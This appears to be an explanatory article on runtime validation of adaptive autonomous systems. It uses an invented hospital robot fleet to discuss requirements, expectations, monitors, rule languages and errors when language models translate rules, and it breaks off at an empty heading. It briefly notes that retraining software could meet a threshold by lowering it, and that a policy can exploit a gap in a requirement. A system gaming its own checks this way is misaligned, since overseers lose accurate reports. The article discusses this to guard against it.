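# Runtime validation of adaptive autonomous systems: checking requirements and expectations after deployment

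## Verification, validation and systems that change after release

Runtime validation checks, while a system is in use, whether it does what the people around it expect and need. Engineers need it most for adaptive autonomous systems, which act with little supervision and keep changing after release. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) lists three characteristics of autonomy: independent decisions towards a goal, limited human intervention, and surroundings too complex to predict. By these criteria, a self-driving car is autonomous, but a robot in an assembly plant is only automated, however clever its software, because its makers control the conditions it will meet.

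An adaptation is a change in the behaviour, structure or parameters of a system already in use. Some systems make such changes themselves, while others are changed by their developers, for instance by retraining the software on recent data. Engineers have traditionally tested a product before release and relied on the results afterwards, which is reasonable as long as the product stays the same and people use it in the conditions the tests covered. An adaptive system may change within a day of release, and the test results would then describe an earlier version.

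### What the two words mean

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation with two questions, which SysML Forum's *How does SysML enable Requirements Verification and Validation (V&V)?* reproduces. The question for verification is "Am I building the product right?" and for validation it is "Am I building the right product?" Boehm's formal definitions follow the Latin roots. Verifying a product means establishing that it corresponds to its specification (*veritas*, truth), and validating it means establishing its fitness or worth for its mission (*valere*, to be worth).

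In Easterbrook's *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), verification compares the software with the specification, and validation compares the specification with what the customer needs. Verification should require no personal judgement if the documents are precise enough, whereas validation is "extremely subjective". A reader asked why engineers would then bother with validation. The reply was that the market can do the job for much consumer software, but that most accidents involving software result from developers misunderstanding the situation in which their product would be used. The reply included no figures, so it is a practitioner's judgement.

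Easterbrook also objects to textbooks that confine validation to the start and end of a project. Requirements change along the way, partly because new software makes new things possible. The same argument applies after release.

Other authors use the words differently. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, warned that the terminology was confusing and conflicting. He defined validation as evaluating finished software to ensure that it is free from failures and complies with its requirements, which is close to what Boehm called verification. Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, collected more definitions. A 2006 manual of the US Federal Aviation Administration restricts validation to making sure that the requirements are correct and complete. In one textbook, engineers compare the system with what the customer initially specified; in another, they compare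 it with the customer's operational need in the most realistic environment achievable. SEBoK's *System Validation*, an entry in an online reference for systems engineers, allows comparison with system requirements "and/or" stakeholder requirements. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, treated verification and validation as a single process for gaining confidence that a system is correct relative to its requirements.

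Confusing validation with verification seems to have practical effects. When Armstrong asked students to name validation risks and early remedies, most named risks to the technical specification, and their remedies were mainly extra tests against it. Few proposed visiting the site or showing a prototype to the people who would use it. This is only one teacher's classroom experience, but it suggests how easily people overlook the customer's actual situation when they treat validation as more verification.

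In modelling, validation also means checking that a model reflects the reality it represents. This is useful because adaptive systems often depend on such models, but a system can fail to meet people's expectations even when its model is accurate.

NASA distinguishes verification, which supplies objective evidence that a product meets every "shall" statement in its requirements document, from validation, which compares the product with stakeholder expectations in the intended environment. Validation includes stakeholders' needs and expectations that no one wrote down.

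Verification and validation can both be done while a system is running. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor reads the system's trace, the recorded sequence of its events or states, and reports whether a formally stated property holds in the current execution. Runtime validation is broader and less exact, because much of what people expect is not formally stated.

### Requirements, expectations and assumptions in an invented hospital

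A small invented case makes the distinctions concrete. A hospital runs a fleet of robots that make 400 deliveries a day, and the developer retrains their route policy (the software that chooses which way each robot goes) every night. The hospital and the developer have agreed on three requirements:

- R1: 95% of deliveries arrive within 10 minutes.
- R2: a robot's speed is at most 0.5 m/s when a person is within 1 m.
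- R3: every accepted request ends in a delivery or an alert within 15 minutes.

Two expectations appear nowhere in the contract:

- E1: nurses can rely on urgent medicines arriving in time.
- E2: patients are not startled or forced aside.

And the tests before release all took one assumption for granted:

- A1: a lift is always available.

A requirement is a stated condition that the system must meet. If two engineers disagree about whether the system meets R1, they can settle it by counting, provided the logs are accurate. An expectation is what a stakeholder relies on the system to do or avoid. It is often unstated and can change without anyone saying so. For example, nurses who have had a month of prompt deliveries may stop keeping a reserve of medicines on the ward, and then depend on the robots more than they did when the contract was signed.

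Stakeholders include everyone who uses, operates, answers for or is affected by the system. Chance and colleagues also include unintended users. E2, for example, is the expectation of a patient who meets a robot in a corridor but didn't ask for a delivery. A robot could fully comply with R2 and still startle someone by coming round a corner silently. Leahy and colleagues see this as a general difficulty with autonomous systems. People expect "reasonable" behaviour and recognise it easily, but find it very hard to write down as requirements.

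An assumption is a statement, about the environment or the system, that earlier evidence depends on. If the lift breaks down and A1 becomes false, the tests that supported R1 are no longer a reason to believe that R1 holds. No requirement has necessarily failed yet, because the robots might still manage 95% by another route.

### What changes, and what changes it

*Towards Practical Runtime Verification and Validation of Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Tamura, Villegas and colleagues, 2013) divides an adaptive system into a target system, which does the work, and an adaptation mechanism, which decides on changes to the target system and carries them out. In the invented hospital, the target system is the fleet with its current route policy, and the adaptation mechanism is the developer's retraining software.

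The mechanism usually runs as a loop of four steps:

1. *Monitor*: collect data about the target system and its surroundings. The robots log each trip, with its route and duration.
2. *Analyse*: decide whether the data call for a change. The retraining software finds the places where trips ran slow.
3. *Plan*: work out the change. Training on the log produces a new route policy.
4. *Execute*: apply the change. The new policy goes onto the robots before the morning shift.

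Tamura and colleagues want explicit checks inside this loop to assess a plan before or after it takes effect. They also point out that engineers can observe most properties of an adaptation mechanism only in the target system. One such property is stability, meaning that the target system converges towards the desired state. If a retraining process switched between two route policies on alternate nights, engineers who looked only at that process could see nothing wrong, because every training run finished normally, while the nurses had alternating good and bad days.

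How much of this engineers can foresee depends on the kind of adaptation. In the mildest kind, described in *From Validation of Medical Devices towards Validation of Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tavčar, Duhovnik and Horváth, 2020), a system tunes its own parameters within a range set by its designers, towards objectives also fixed in advance. If such a system only switches among a few known configurations, engineers can check every one before release.

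Self-reconfiguration goes further, because the system changes its own structure while running, for example by adding or replacing components. There can then be far too many possible configurations to check one by one, and the system may reach a state that no designer foresaw. If a system learns in operation, its experience shapes its later behaviour, so two initially identical units can behave differently after a few weeks in different buildings. Tavčar and colleagues conclude that traditional validation, which people complete before the product goes into use, does not work for systems whose adaptation is only partly foreseeable.

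Frequent retraining by the developer is easier to control than learning while the robot drives. The policy on the hospital robots stays fixed during the day and changes in one step, at a known hour, under the control of an identifiable company, so someone could hold back a new version. This advantage is limited because a nightly schedule leaves only a few hours for checks, and nurses and patients still encounter an unfamiliar policy each morning.

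### Evidence before release and evidence in use

Evidence about a system comes from design time, when engineers analyse models and code; test time, when they run the system in situations they choose; and run time, when the system does its actual work.

| Source of evidence | What engineers can observe | What they must assume | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design time | All behaviours of a model, or the code itself | The model matches the system and its surroundings | When an adaptation or a change in the surroundings makes the model wrong |
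| Test time | The system, or a simulation of it, in selected situations | The selected situations resemble real use, and the tested version is the one in service | When the version changes or the conditions of use move away from the tests |
| Run time | The system in real conditions, but only in situations that actually occurred | Sensors and logs are accurate; for any forecast, tomorrow resembles today | As a record, never; as a forecast, often at the next adaptation |

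Design-time evidence can be the strongest kind within its limits. A mathematical proof covers every case in a model, including cases that testers would never think of, whereas testing can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. However, Leahy and colleagues note that a designer cannot model the unknown aspects of an environment, and that the system may itself alter that environment.

An adaptation need not invalidate all the evidence gathered before release. Tamura and colleagues hold that traditional methods remain effective for the parts of a system that do not adapt. Suppose the invented robots' speed limiter is a separate program that retraining never changes. The earlier evidence for R2 can then remain valid through hundreds of new route policies, provided that the sensors still detect people as well as they did. But a new policy can invalidate the evidence for R1, because delivery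 times depend directly on the routes. Developers therefore also have to decide when each check should be run.

Checking a system while it runs can involve fewer cases than checking it before release. Before release, an engineer has to consider every combination of conditions that might arise, and ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations. Once the system is running, most conditions have known values. If eight of the ten are known, four combinations remain. Tamura and colleagues therefore suggest that methods that require too much computation for the whole system might be practical for its current state and the states likely to follow. They offer this as a hypothesis and report no measurements.

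Developers still need evidence before they release a system. Leahy and colleagues discuss a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving on major highways in daylight. Demonstrating this from road data alone would mean fielding an unverified system for a long time. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, developers would need about three million hours without an accident to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million hours. A hundred cars driving nonstop would take nearly three and a half years to accumulate those hours. If the software were retrained nightly, it would be replaced more than 1,200 times in that period, so no single version would have driven the three million hours.

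The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. The developer replaced the route policy on Tuesday night, so that day's 400 deliveries are excellent evidence about a policy that is no longer in use.

### The viability zone

Engineers need a way to specify what must stay true while the system and its surroundings change. Tamura and colleagues propose the viability zone, the set of states in which a system meets its adaptation goals, their term for its requirements and desired properties. Measurable variables of the system and its surroundings describe the zone, each with its acceptable values. Each goal can have its own zone, and these partial zones combine into a global one. If all the goals apply at once, the system presumably must be inside every partial zone.

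The worked example is an online shop that runs on rented cloud computers. The shop must provide its clients with a certain capacity for processing orders at each of three load levels: normal, raised when special offers circulate on social networks, and peak in seasons such as Black Friday. The variables are the number of orders processed per unit of time, the popularity of the offers and the season. The adaptation mechanism adds components as load approaches the next level and removes them when load falls.

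The contract then changes while the system is running. The shop now also promises maximum response times, and the limit for premium customers is 90% of the limit for regular ones. This adds response time as a new dimension of the zone. A shop that was inside the old zone may be outside the new one even though its code has not changed, and monitoring only the order count would not detect this.

Adaptation itself can also change the zone. When the mechanism adds or removes components, or alters its own control method, some variables appear and others disappear. Conventional engineering assumes that the corresponding space of acceptable solutions stays fixed. Tamura and colleagues conclude that the checks must change along with the zone, and that software should generate them automatically from each modification.

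A viability zone contains only the goals that someone has put into it, which limits its use for validation. For the invented fleet, R1, R2 and R3 would define the zone, but not E1.

### 96% on time, and 60% on one ward

After one night's retraining, the invented fleet delivers 384 of its 400 loads (96%) within 10 minutes. This meets R1, which requires 95%.

All 16 late deliveries were to one far ward, which receives 40 deliveries a day. On-time deliveries there were 24 out of 40, or 60%, while all 360 deliveries elsewhere arrived on time. Nurses on the far ward cannot rely on urgent medicines arriving in time, so E1 fails.

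The sensors worked and the counts were correct. R1 constrains only an average, so it does not distinguish 16 late deliveries scattered over the building from 16 at one door. If a ward receives a share *w* of all deliveries, R1 can hold while the on-time rate on that ward falls to 1 − 0.05/*w*. For the far ward, where *w* is 0.1, R1 would have allowed a rate as low as 50%. A ward with 20 deliveries a day could receive all of them late without violating R1.

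R1 should have set a minimum for each ward, and the hospital would be wise to add one. But people tend to discover which minimum was missing only after the system's behavior has fallen below it. For example, a later policy might meet every ward's daily minimum but concentrate its delays in the half hour when shifts change.

Requirement and expectation can come apart in the other direction too, which gives four combinations:

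| R1 | E1 | What it could look like in the invented hospital | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | A few routine loads arrive late, on different wards | No action on this account |
| Met | Not met | The 16 late deliveries all fall on the far ward | A gap in the requirement, and a policy that exploits it |
| Not met | Met | More than 20 deliveries are late, all of them linen that nobody is waiting for | A breach to report, and perhaps a requirement that measures the wrong thing |
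| Not met | Not met | The only working lift fails and medicines are late throughout the building | A plain failure, probably with an assumption behind it |

Verification raises an alarm in both rows where R1 is not met, including the one where the nurses have no complaint, but not in the row where R1 holds and the far ward is not served. With a product that never changes, a hospital might find such a gap once and repair it. But the robots' route policy changes every morning, so the fleet can move overnight from the top row of the table to the one below it while the R1 figure stays at 96%.

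## Choosing what to check and putting expectations into checkable form

A program can monitor only what someone has defined, and in the invented hospital nobody had defined E1. Before writing a monitor, engineers have to find out what people rely on, decide when to check each item, and put it into a form a computer can evaluate.

### Listing and sorting

The list should contain requirements, expectations and assumptions, each with the names of the people who care about it, because someone will later have to say whether a check measures the right thing. The names also expose gaps. If the cleaners don't appear on the hospital's list, probably nobody asked them.

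Tamura and colleagues ask which properties engineers can check only at design time, with nothing running; only at configuration time, when someone sets up a version for use; only at run time; or at more than one of these stages. Their example is an adaptation mechanism that learns. Before deployment, engineers can check whether its training covered the adaptation cases they had defined in advance. To find out whether the learned adaptations work, they have to observe the adapted system.

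Many items turn out to belong to more than one stage, so it helps to split them. One workable procedure is:

1. Write each item as a single sentence, mark it as a requirement, an expectation or an assumption, and name its stakeholders.
2. Ask the four questions. If the answer is "more than one", divide the item until each part has a single answer.
3. For each part that engineers can settle before release, write down what the result takes for granted, and add that to the list as a new assumption.
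4. For each part left to run time, name the data that would reveal a failure. If no such data exist, find an indicator, a measurable quantity that can stand in for the item.
5. Rank the run-time parts by the harm that an unnoticed failure would do.

For the invented fleet, the result might look like this:

| Item | Who relies on it | Before release | At each nightly installation | Only in operation |
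|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Hospital managers | Nothing that lasts | Simulate recent requests with the new policy | Count arrivals |
| R2 | Everyone in the corridors | Prove that the limiter caps speed whenever the sensors report a person within 1 m | Confirm that the installed limiter is the proven one | Find out whether the sensors miss people |
| R3 | Ward staff | Prove that a timer sends an alert if no delivery occurs | Check each ward's alert address | Confirm that alerts reach someone |
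| E1 | Nurses, and patients who need the medicine | Nothing that lasts | Read the simulated times ward by ward | Follow an indicator |
| E2 | Patients and visitors | Rule out sudden acceleration | Look for new routes past beds and waiting areas | Follow an indicator and ask people |
| A1 | The developer, whose tests depend on it | Nothing | Look up planned lift maintenance | Read the lift's status |

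R2 shows why step 3 is included. The proof for the limiter assumes that the sensors detect people, so that assumption goes on the list as a separate item.

Step 4 has a counterpart in the online shop example from Tamura and colleagues. The shop's contract has a machine-readable form that records the promised limits, the variables that affect them, and how to monitor those variables. An item without such an entry can stay on a list for years without anyone noticing that there is no data about it.

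### Checks on the retraining itself

The adaptation mechanism needs its own entries. Tamura and colleagues reproduce a classification by Villegas and colleagues that sorts nine properties by how engineers can check them and where they can observe them. The second column below applies each property to the invented hospital.

| Property | Meaning for the nightly retraining | How to check it | Where to observe it |
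|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Successive policies converge on good service | Running | Target system |
| Accuracy | Policies come close to the delivery targets | Running | Target system |
| Settling time | The fleet recovers quickly after a change such as a new ward | Running | Both |
| Small overshoot | Helping one slow ward does not starve the others | Running | Target system |
| Robustness | Retraining copes with missing or faulty logs | Running | Adaptation mechanism |
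| Termination | Every training run finishes | Without running | Adaptation mechanism |
| Consistency | All robots end up with compatible policies and maps | Either way | Target system |
| Scalability | Retraining keeps up as wards and robots join | Running | Both |
| Security | Nobody can tamper with the logs or the policy | Running | Both |

Seven of the nine properties can only be checked on a running system, and only termination can be checked entirely by analysis beforehand. This classification is only a starting point. Engineers find many security faults by reading code, for example, and a proof that training eventually finishes doesn't help much if a hospital needs it to finish before the morning shift.

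Tamura and colleagues also concede that good metrics for adaptive systems are scarce. Once "stability" is on the list, someone therefore still has to choose the variable to measure, the number of nights to measure it over, and the size of swing that counts as unstable.

### How much of the assurance can move to run time

Tavčar and colleagues propose dividing validation between the designers and the system. The designers assess risks, test the critical parts and write a validation plan. The plan includes overloading the system, making critical parts fail, giving it wrong instructions and checking that it can switch to a safe mode. The designers also choose a set of worst cases to form the core of the system's own checks. In operation, the system validates itself before and after any modification that could affect how it works. A less demanding system can do this when idle, which for the hospital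 fleet would mean at night.

Tavčar and colleagues propose that, at the end of the design phase, an independent team must approve the system's ability to control and validate itself in unknown circumstances. They admit that this is hard and that validating the self-validation is an open problem. For the near future, they consider it realistic to allow adaptation only within predefined limits, under a supervising safety mechanism. They base the proposal on a literature survey and report no trial of it.

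Much of the system's share under this scheme is really verification, because the program compares its parameters with a policy that the designers wrote.

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) give a reason for doing more checking at run time. In conventional risk analysis, engineers go through hazards case by case and build a countermeasure for each. Sifakis and Harel consider this method prohibitive where the surroundings are so unpredictable, and they cite a study that found 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. They describe a trend away from correctness at design time towards assurance at run time, in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted system and hands control to a trusted one if an essential property fails.

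According to Tavčar and colleagues, Schneider and Trapp argued in 2011 that a complete safety analysis at run time would demand too much intelligence and creativity from a system. They instead favoured conditional safety certificates, in which engineers do the creative part in advance and leave certain conditions open for the system to evaluate in operation.

The two positions are similar in that both move evaluation to run time and leave people to decide what is worth evaluating. Sifakis and Harel, too, write that risk analysis cannot be fully automated and requires common sense. Their trusted parts need conventional, model-based development and validation, and their monitor needs a list of essential properties.

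It remains disputed whether people can write a short list of essential properties when the hazards are too numerous to list. They probably can for collisions, because a monitor can measure the distance to the nearest person without a list of the reasons a robot might come too close. E1 is less suited to such a list because the harm depends on what a nurse does when the medicine is late, which no robot measures.

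The objection about creativity is also weaker now, because a language model can produce a plausible list of hazards within a minute. But somebody has to judge whether the list is complete and whether a formal version of it preserves the intended meaning, and the evidence on translation below is a reason for caution.

### Goal models and tolerable deviation

Engineers can use several notations to turn a sentence like E1 into something a program can evaluate. The notations address different difficulties, and a project can combine them.

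A goal model breaks a broad aim into smaller ones until a component or a person can achieve each of them. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson (1997), in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, supplied a formula that captures its logic:

K, S ⊢ R

K stands for knowledge about the surroundings, S for the machine's specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from K and S together. For the invented fleet, let R be "an urgent medicine reaches a nurse within 10 minutes of the request", and let S state that a robot sets off at once and takes the quickest open route. R doesn't follow from S alone. K has to include A1 and statements that nobody in the hospital had listed: the pharmacy has the package ready, and someone on the ward is free to take it.

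If any of these is false, the argument for R fails even though the robots fully satisfy S. Goal models are therefore good at exposing hidden assumptions, but they are less helpful for deciding how much delay is acceptable.

RELAX is a requirements language for that question. Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues (2009), in *RELAX*, let an author separate requirements that must always hold from those that may bend when conditions are bad. R2 would keep its plain SHALL. A requirement for linen, which nobody urgently needs, could use one of the language's flexible operators:

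*Linen SHALL arrive AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE.*

Such a requirement is satisfied to a degree between 0 and 1, which is highest with no delay and falls as the delay grows. Whoever writes the requirement chooses the curve. With a made-up curve of 1 − *t*/60, where *t* is the delay in minutes, linen that takes 15 minutes scores 0.75 and linen that takes 45 minutes scores 0.25.

The author also records what is uncertain in the environment (ENV), what the system can observe (MON) and how the two are related (REL). For linen, ENV could be the stock left on the ward, MON the time since the last delivery, and REL a rule for estimating the stock from that time. Recording these is a good habit for any indicator, because an error in REL can make the indicator wrong.

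A flexible requirement never plainly fails, so somebody must still choose the degree of satisfaction below which people should act. The curve that assigns these degrees is also a judgement about other people's convenience, but it is easy to mistake for a technical detail.

### Requirements about requirements

Silva Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues (2011) introduced requirements about the success or failure of other requirements, in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*. One of their patterns sets a success rate. Applied to the invented fleet, it could read:

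*SuccessRate(urgent medicine handed over within 10 minutes, 90%, one day), for each ward*

Such a rule can also target an assumption, so the hospital could require A1 to hold for a given share of the time.

R1 already has this structure, with all the building's deliveries as its population. Writing R1 as an awareness requirement would have meant specifying the target, rate, period and population separately. That would not have fixed R1, but it might have prompted someone to ask about the wards.

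### Rules with exceptions

Many expectations about behaviour are sensible defaults with exceptions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use a form of rule that Townsend and colleagues devised for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, abbreviated as SLEEC:

*IF C₀ THEN O₀, UNLESS C₁ IN WHICH CASE O₁, UNLESS C₂ IN WHICH CASE O₂*

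Each C is a condition and each O an obligation. If several exceptions apply, the last one in the list takes priority.

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine such rules for a robot that assists patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre, and refined them with outside experts. One applies during exercise sessions. By default, if the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. Three exceptions follow, in this order:

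1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks for their input on its screen.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it announces that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

Even this careful rule can be read in two ways because of the word "unless", and the robot will follow whichever reading the programmer had in mind. If a patient has done every repetition and now has a painful knee, the stated order of priority means that the third exception applies and the robot alerts a nurse. But De Sanctis and colleagues also explain that the check for physical problems comes only after encouragement, to avoid needless interruptions. On that reading, the robot shows this patient the next exercise. They add that severe physical problems belong in the robot's main program and not in these rules, which limits the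 danger.

A SLEEC rule for E2 in the invented hospital could be:

*IF a person is in the robot's way THEN stop and wait,*
*UNLESS the robot carries an urgent medicine IN WHICH CASE ask quietly for room,*
*UNLESS the person cannot easily move IN WHICH CASE take another route.*

With this order, a patient on crutches takes priority over an urgent medicine. If someone swapped the two exceptions, the robot would ask the patient to move. Because the order determines whether E1 or E2 takes priority, nurses and patients should have a say in it.

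### Working E1 through

The stakeholders for E1 are the ward nurses and, indirectly, the patients who need the medicines. Nurses are the people to ask what "in time" means. Suppose they say an urgent medicine should be in a nurse's hands within 10 minutes of the request.

The measure has to be split by ward, because the average over the building hid the problem. It also has to be split by urgency. Suppose 10 of the far ward's 40 daily deliveries are urgent medicines, the deliveries that E1 is about. On the day when 16 deliveries to that ward were late, the late ones could have included none of the urgent medicines or all ten, so the ward's 60% on-time rate does not show whether E1 was met.

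For a ward *w* on day *d*, the indicator is:

I(*w*, *d*) = (urgent requests handed over within 10 minutes) / (all urgent requests)

A request that never ends in a handover counts as late, unless the ward withdrew it because the patient no longer needed the medicine. A ward with no urgent requests that day gets no score, because recording 100% would count a lack of evidence as success.

The hospital then requires I(*w*, *d*) to be at least 90% on every ward, every day. For a ward with 10 urgent requests in a day, this allows one late medicine. R1's 95% threshold would have allowed none, because 9 out of 10 is only 90%. In the invented case, four of the far ward's 10 urgent medicines arrived late, so the indicator is 60% and the check fails.

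Ten requests are a small sample. If each urgent medicine had an independent 95% chance of being on time, the ward would still miss the threshold by chance about one day in twelve. If the chance were only 80%, the ward would still pass on 38% of days. A week's data would give a firmer answer, but it would combine results from seven different route policies. The daily figure is therefore a reason to look more closely, but only weak evidence for or against any one policy.

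The hospital should write down what the indicator misses:

- Nurses who have lost confidence may fetch medicines themselves. Their requests vanish from the count, and the indicator can improve as the service gets worse.
- Staff may mark routine items as urgent to get them sooner, or give up marking anything.
- Some medicines are needed in three minutes, and some "urgent" ones can wait for half an hour.
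- A punctual delivery can contain the wrong medicine.

Only evidence from the nurses themselves can cover the first of these properly.

Finally, someone must be responsible for the definition. In the invented hospital, the head of nursing may change the threshold or the meaning of "urgent" after consulting the pharmacy, and records the date and reason. The developer may only propose changes. The retraining software must have no access to the threshold, because the easiest way to meet it would be to lower it.

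### Errors in translation

Most nurses and many engineers lack the training to write formal rules. A language model can write the rules for them, but it may misstate what they intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on the safety of agents built on language models, identifies specification as the bottleneck. It reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct, meaning they described the intended problem.

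The figure comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. An author uses it to state the starting situation, the permitted actions and the goal, so that a planning program can search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Zuo and colleagues built 145,918 pairs, each containing a description and a correct PDDL problem, from three standard puzzles: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

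To score a translation, the software turns both the model's version and the correct one into graphs of objects and relations. It adds whatever the stated goal implies and tests whether the two graphs have the same structure. Two texts that look different can therefore count as equivalent.

GPT-4o, without extra training, produced text that a program could parse in 96.1% of cases and a problem that a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. In nearly 70% of cases, then, the planner would have found a plan for the wrong problem. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B after training on the benchmark's own examples. Because the two results come from different models and set-ups, they do not show the range of what language models achieve.

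The benchmark also overstates how badly the models misunderstood the text. Many errors arose because the models declared types for the objects, as PDDL authors often do, although the supplied domain had none. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mismatch. The models tested date from 2024.

Newer models do much better on an easier task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 the rules of a domain and a list of its objects, and asked them to translate only the goal into PDDL. The models scored between 92% and 96% on 90 goals written by employees of the company where all three researchers work. More than half came from people who had never written PDDL.

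For 45 of the 90 goals, the right answer was that the goal could not be expressed in the domain. A model that always gave this answer would have scored 50%, so the percentages aren't comparable with those of *Planetarium*. The mistakes on these 45 goals are the most relevant to validation. Each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of them (4% to 9%) instead of declining. The models made many more such errors with an earlier version of the instructions, which did not explain why a goal might be inexpressible.

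E2 is one such case. The robots' logs contain positions and speeds, but nothing that records whether anyone was startled. A translator that always tries to produce a rule will write one about distance, and that rule will run without errors. People reading the results may then mistake it for a check of E2.

Language models can make simple mistakes when they translate instructions into goals. In tests reported in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a model put blocks in the wrong order when the instruction listed them from top to bottom. It also sometimes copied the number of stacks from the example in its prompt, writing a goal for two stacks when the user had asked for four.

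Dantas and colleagues describe the consequence as false assurance, where a checker that works correctly on a wrong formula can report "no violation" for an unsafe plan. They found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains. They acknowledge that their evidence is thin and give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. But the risk doesn't depend on the exact error rate or on the use of language models, since a hurried engineer can make the same mistakes.

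### Checking a rule with example traces

Zuo and colleagues could measure whether a translation was correct because they already had the right answer in formal form. A hospital needs the translation because it has no formal version, but it does have people who can recognise good and bad service.

So engineers can show stakeholders short traces, told as small stories, and ask whether each one is acceptable. They then compare the answers with the verdicts of the formal rule. Suppose someone has translated E1 as "every urgent delivery arrives at most 10 minutes after the fleet accepts the request". Four invented traces are enough to show trouble:

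| Trace | Verdict of the rule | Verdict of the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Request 08:00, acceptance 08:07, arrival and handover 08:16 | Pass, 9 minutes | Too late, after a wait of 16 minutes |
| Request and acceptance 09:00, arrival 09:08, handover 09:19 | Pass, 8 minutes | Too late, because nobody knew the robot was at the door |
| Request and acceptance 10:00, cancellation 10:09, no arrival | None, since there was no delivery | A failure, because she gave up and walked to the pharmacy |
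| Request and acceptance 11:00, arrival and handover 11:11 | Fail, 11 minutes | Fine, because the dose was due at noon |

The first two traces show that time has to be measured from request to handover, as in the indicator above. The third shows why requests without a handover have to count. The fourth is a problem for the indicator too, and suggests that some medicines need their own deadline or that someone marked a routine item as urgent.

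To choose between two candidate rules, φ₁ and φ₂, engineers can look for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other (φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ or φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₁). For many formal languages, software can do this search. The stakeholder's verdict on the trace then eliminates one candidate. Showing people such a trace is far more efficient than showing them random examples, most of which both rules would judge alike. If no such trace exists, the rules are equivalent, so either will do.

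Dantas and colleagues describe related tools that ask the user about ambiguous requirements, and report that errors persist when requirements are novel or ambiguous. Traces are also limited to events that the system logs, so they can't show a nurse whether a patient was startled or calm. Agreeing on a few traces leaves infinitely many others untested. Two nurses may also judge the same trace differently, a problem that doesn't come from the formula.

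### When stakeholders disagree or change their minds

In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) start from such disagreements and borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of the non-negotiable limits set by law, regulation and safety. Soft ethics concerns the choices that remain within those limits, where several courses of action may be defensible.

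Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Airspace rules are fixed, but how much the drone may disturb wildlife to get better data, or how close to people's homes it may film, depends on the season, the place and the mood of the community. They argue that the system should treat such preferences as run-time requirements, which it collects, revises and negotiates during operation. They criticise existing work on SLEEC rules for not accounting for values that change while the system is running.

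They also use the term ethical uncertainty for cases where stakeholders state an expectation openly but it has no single correct interpretation. Better interviews cannot remove this uncertainty. For example, "Patients are not forced aside" could mean that the robot must always give way, or only that it must never touch anyone, and reasonable people may disagree about which is right.

They argue that designers should write meta-requirements, which specify how the system acquires, represents, updates and enforces preferences, and leave the preferences themselves open. For the invented hospital, a meta-requirement could set a procedure for resolving the conflict between sleeping patients and waiting nurses: "A ward may ask for slower robots at night. The change takes effect if R2 still holds and the simulated E1 indicator stays at 90% or above on every ward. Otherwise the head of nursing decides."

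It is much less clear whether software should do the negotiating. Autili and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods of automated negotiation deal mostly with prices and resources, where the parties can compare offers on a common scale. Sleep and prompt medicine have no such scale. Their paper is a research agenda and proposes no tested method. In the more modest approach of De Sanctis and colleagues, people can add or remove rules while the robot is in service, but the robot doesn't negotiate over them. That is probably enough for now in a hospital where wards can settle conflicts by telephone.

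A check can go out of date even if the robots' behaviour stays the same. If the wards agree on quieter nights in March, a rule written in January may report failures that nobody minds, or pass behaviour that patients no longer accept. Each formal rule therefore needs a date, an owner and its example traces attached, so that the next group of nurses can review the traces and say where they disagree.

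## Monitoring stated requirements while the system runs

R1, R2 and R3 are precise enough for a program to check them against what the robots do each day. To check a requirement, engineers choose the relevant events, instrument the system to report them, write the requirement as a formal property, generate a monitor from that property and read the monitor's verdicts.

### Choosing events and collecting them

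R3 concerns three events: the fleet accepts a request, a robot delivers the load, or the system sends an alert. Each event record needs a time and a request number. Suppose the fleet accepts requests 17 and 18 but delivers only number 18. Without the numbers, the trace is "accepted, accepted, delivered". A delivery follows both acceptances, so a simple monitor would detect no violation.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives a general test for such omissions: executions that look identical to the monitor must deserve the same verdict. The trace without numbers fails this test because it would look the same if the fleet had logged request 17 twice by mistake and then delivered it, which is harmless.

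Engineers then have to get the events out of the system. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025), a dissertation based on work with drones, describes adding wiring to carry signals to the monitor or adding code to publish them. Ideally, the signals already travel over a shared connection, so the monitor can listen without any change to the system.

A monitor that runs on the same computer as the system can read internal data and use the same clock, but one crash can stop both. A monitor on a separate computer is protected from such a crash, but it has access to fewer signals, and synchronising the clocks takes more work. In the invented hospital, the monitor for R2 belongs on each robot, where distance and speed readings arrive several times a second. The monitor for R3 belongs on a hospital server, because a robot with a dead battery can't report that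 it has failed to deliver.

### Writing the property in temporal logic

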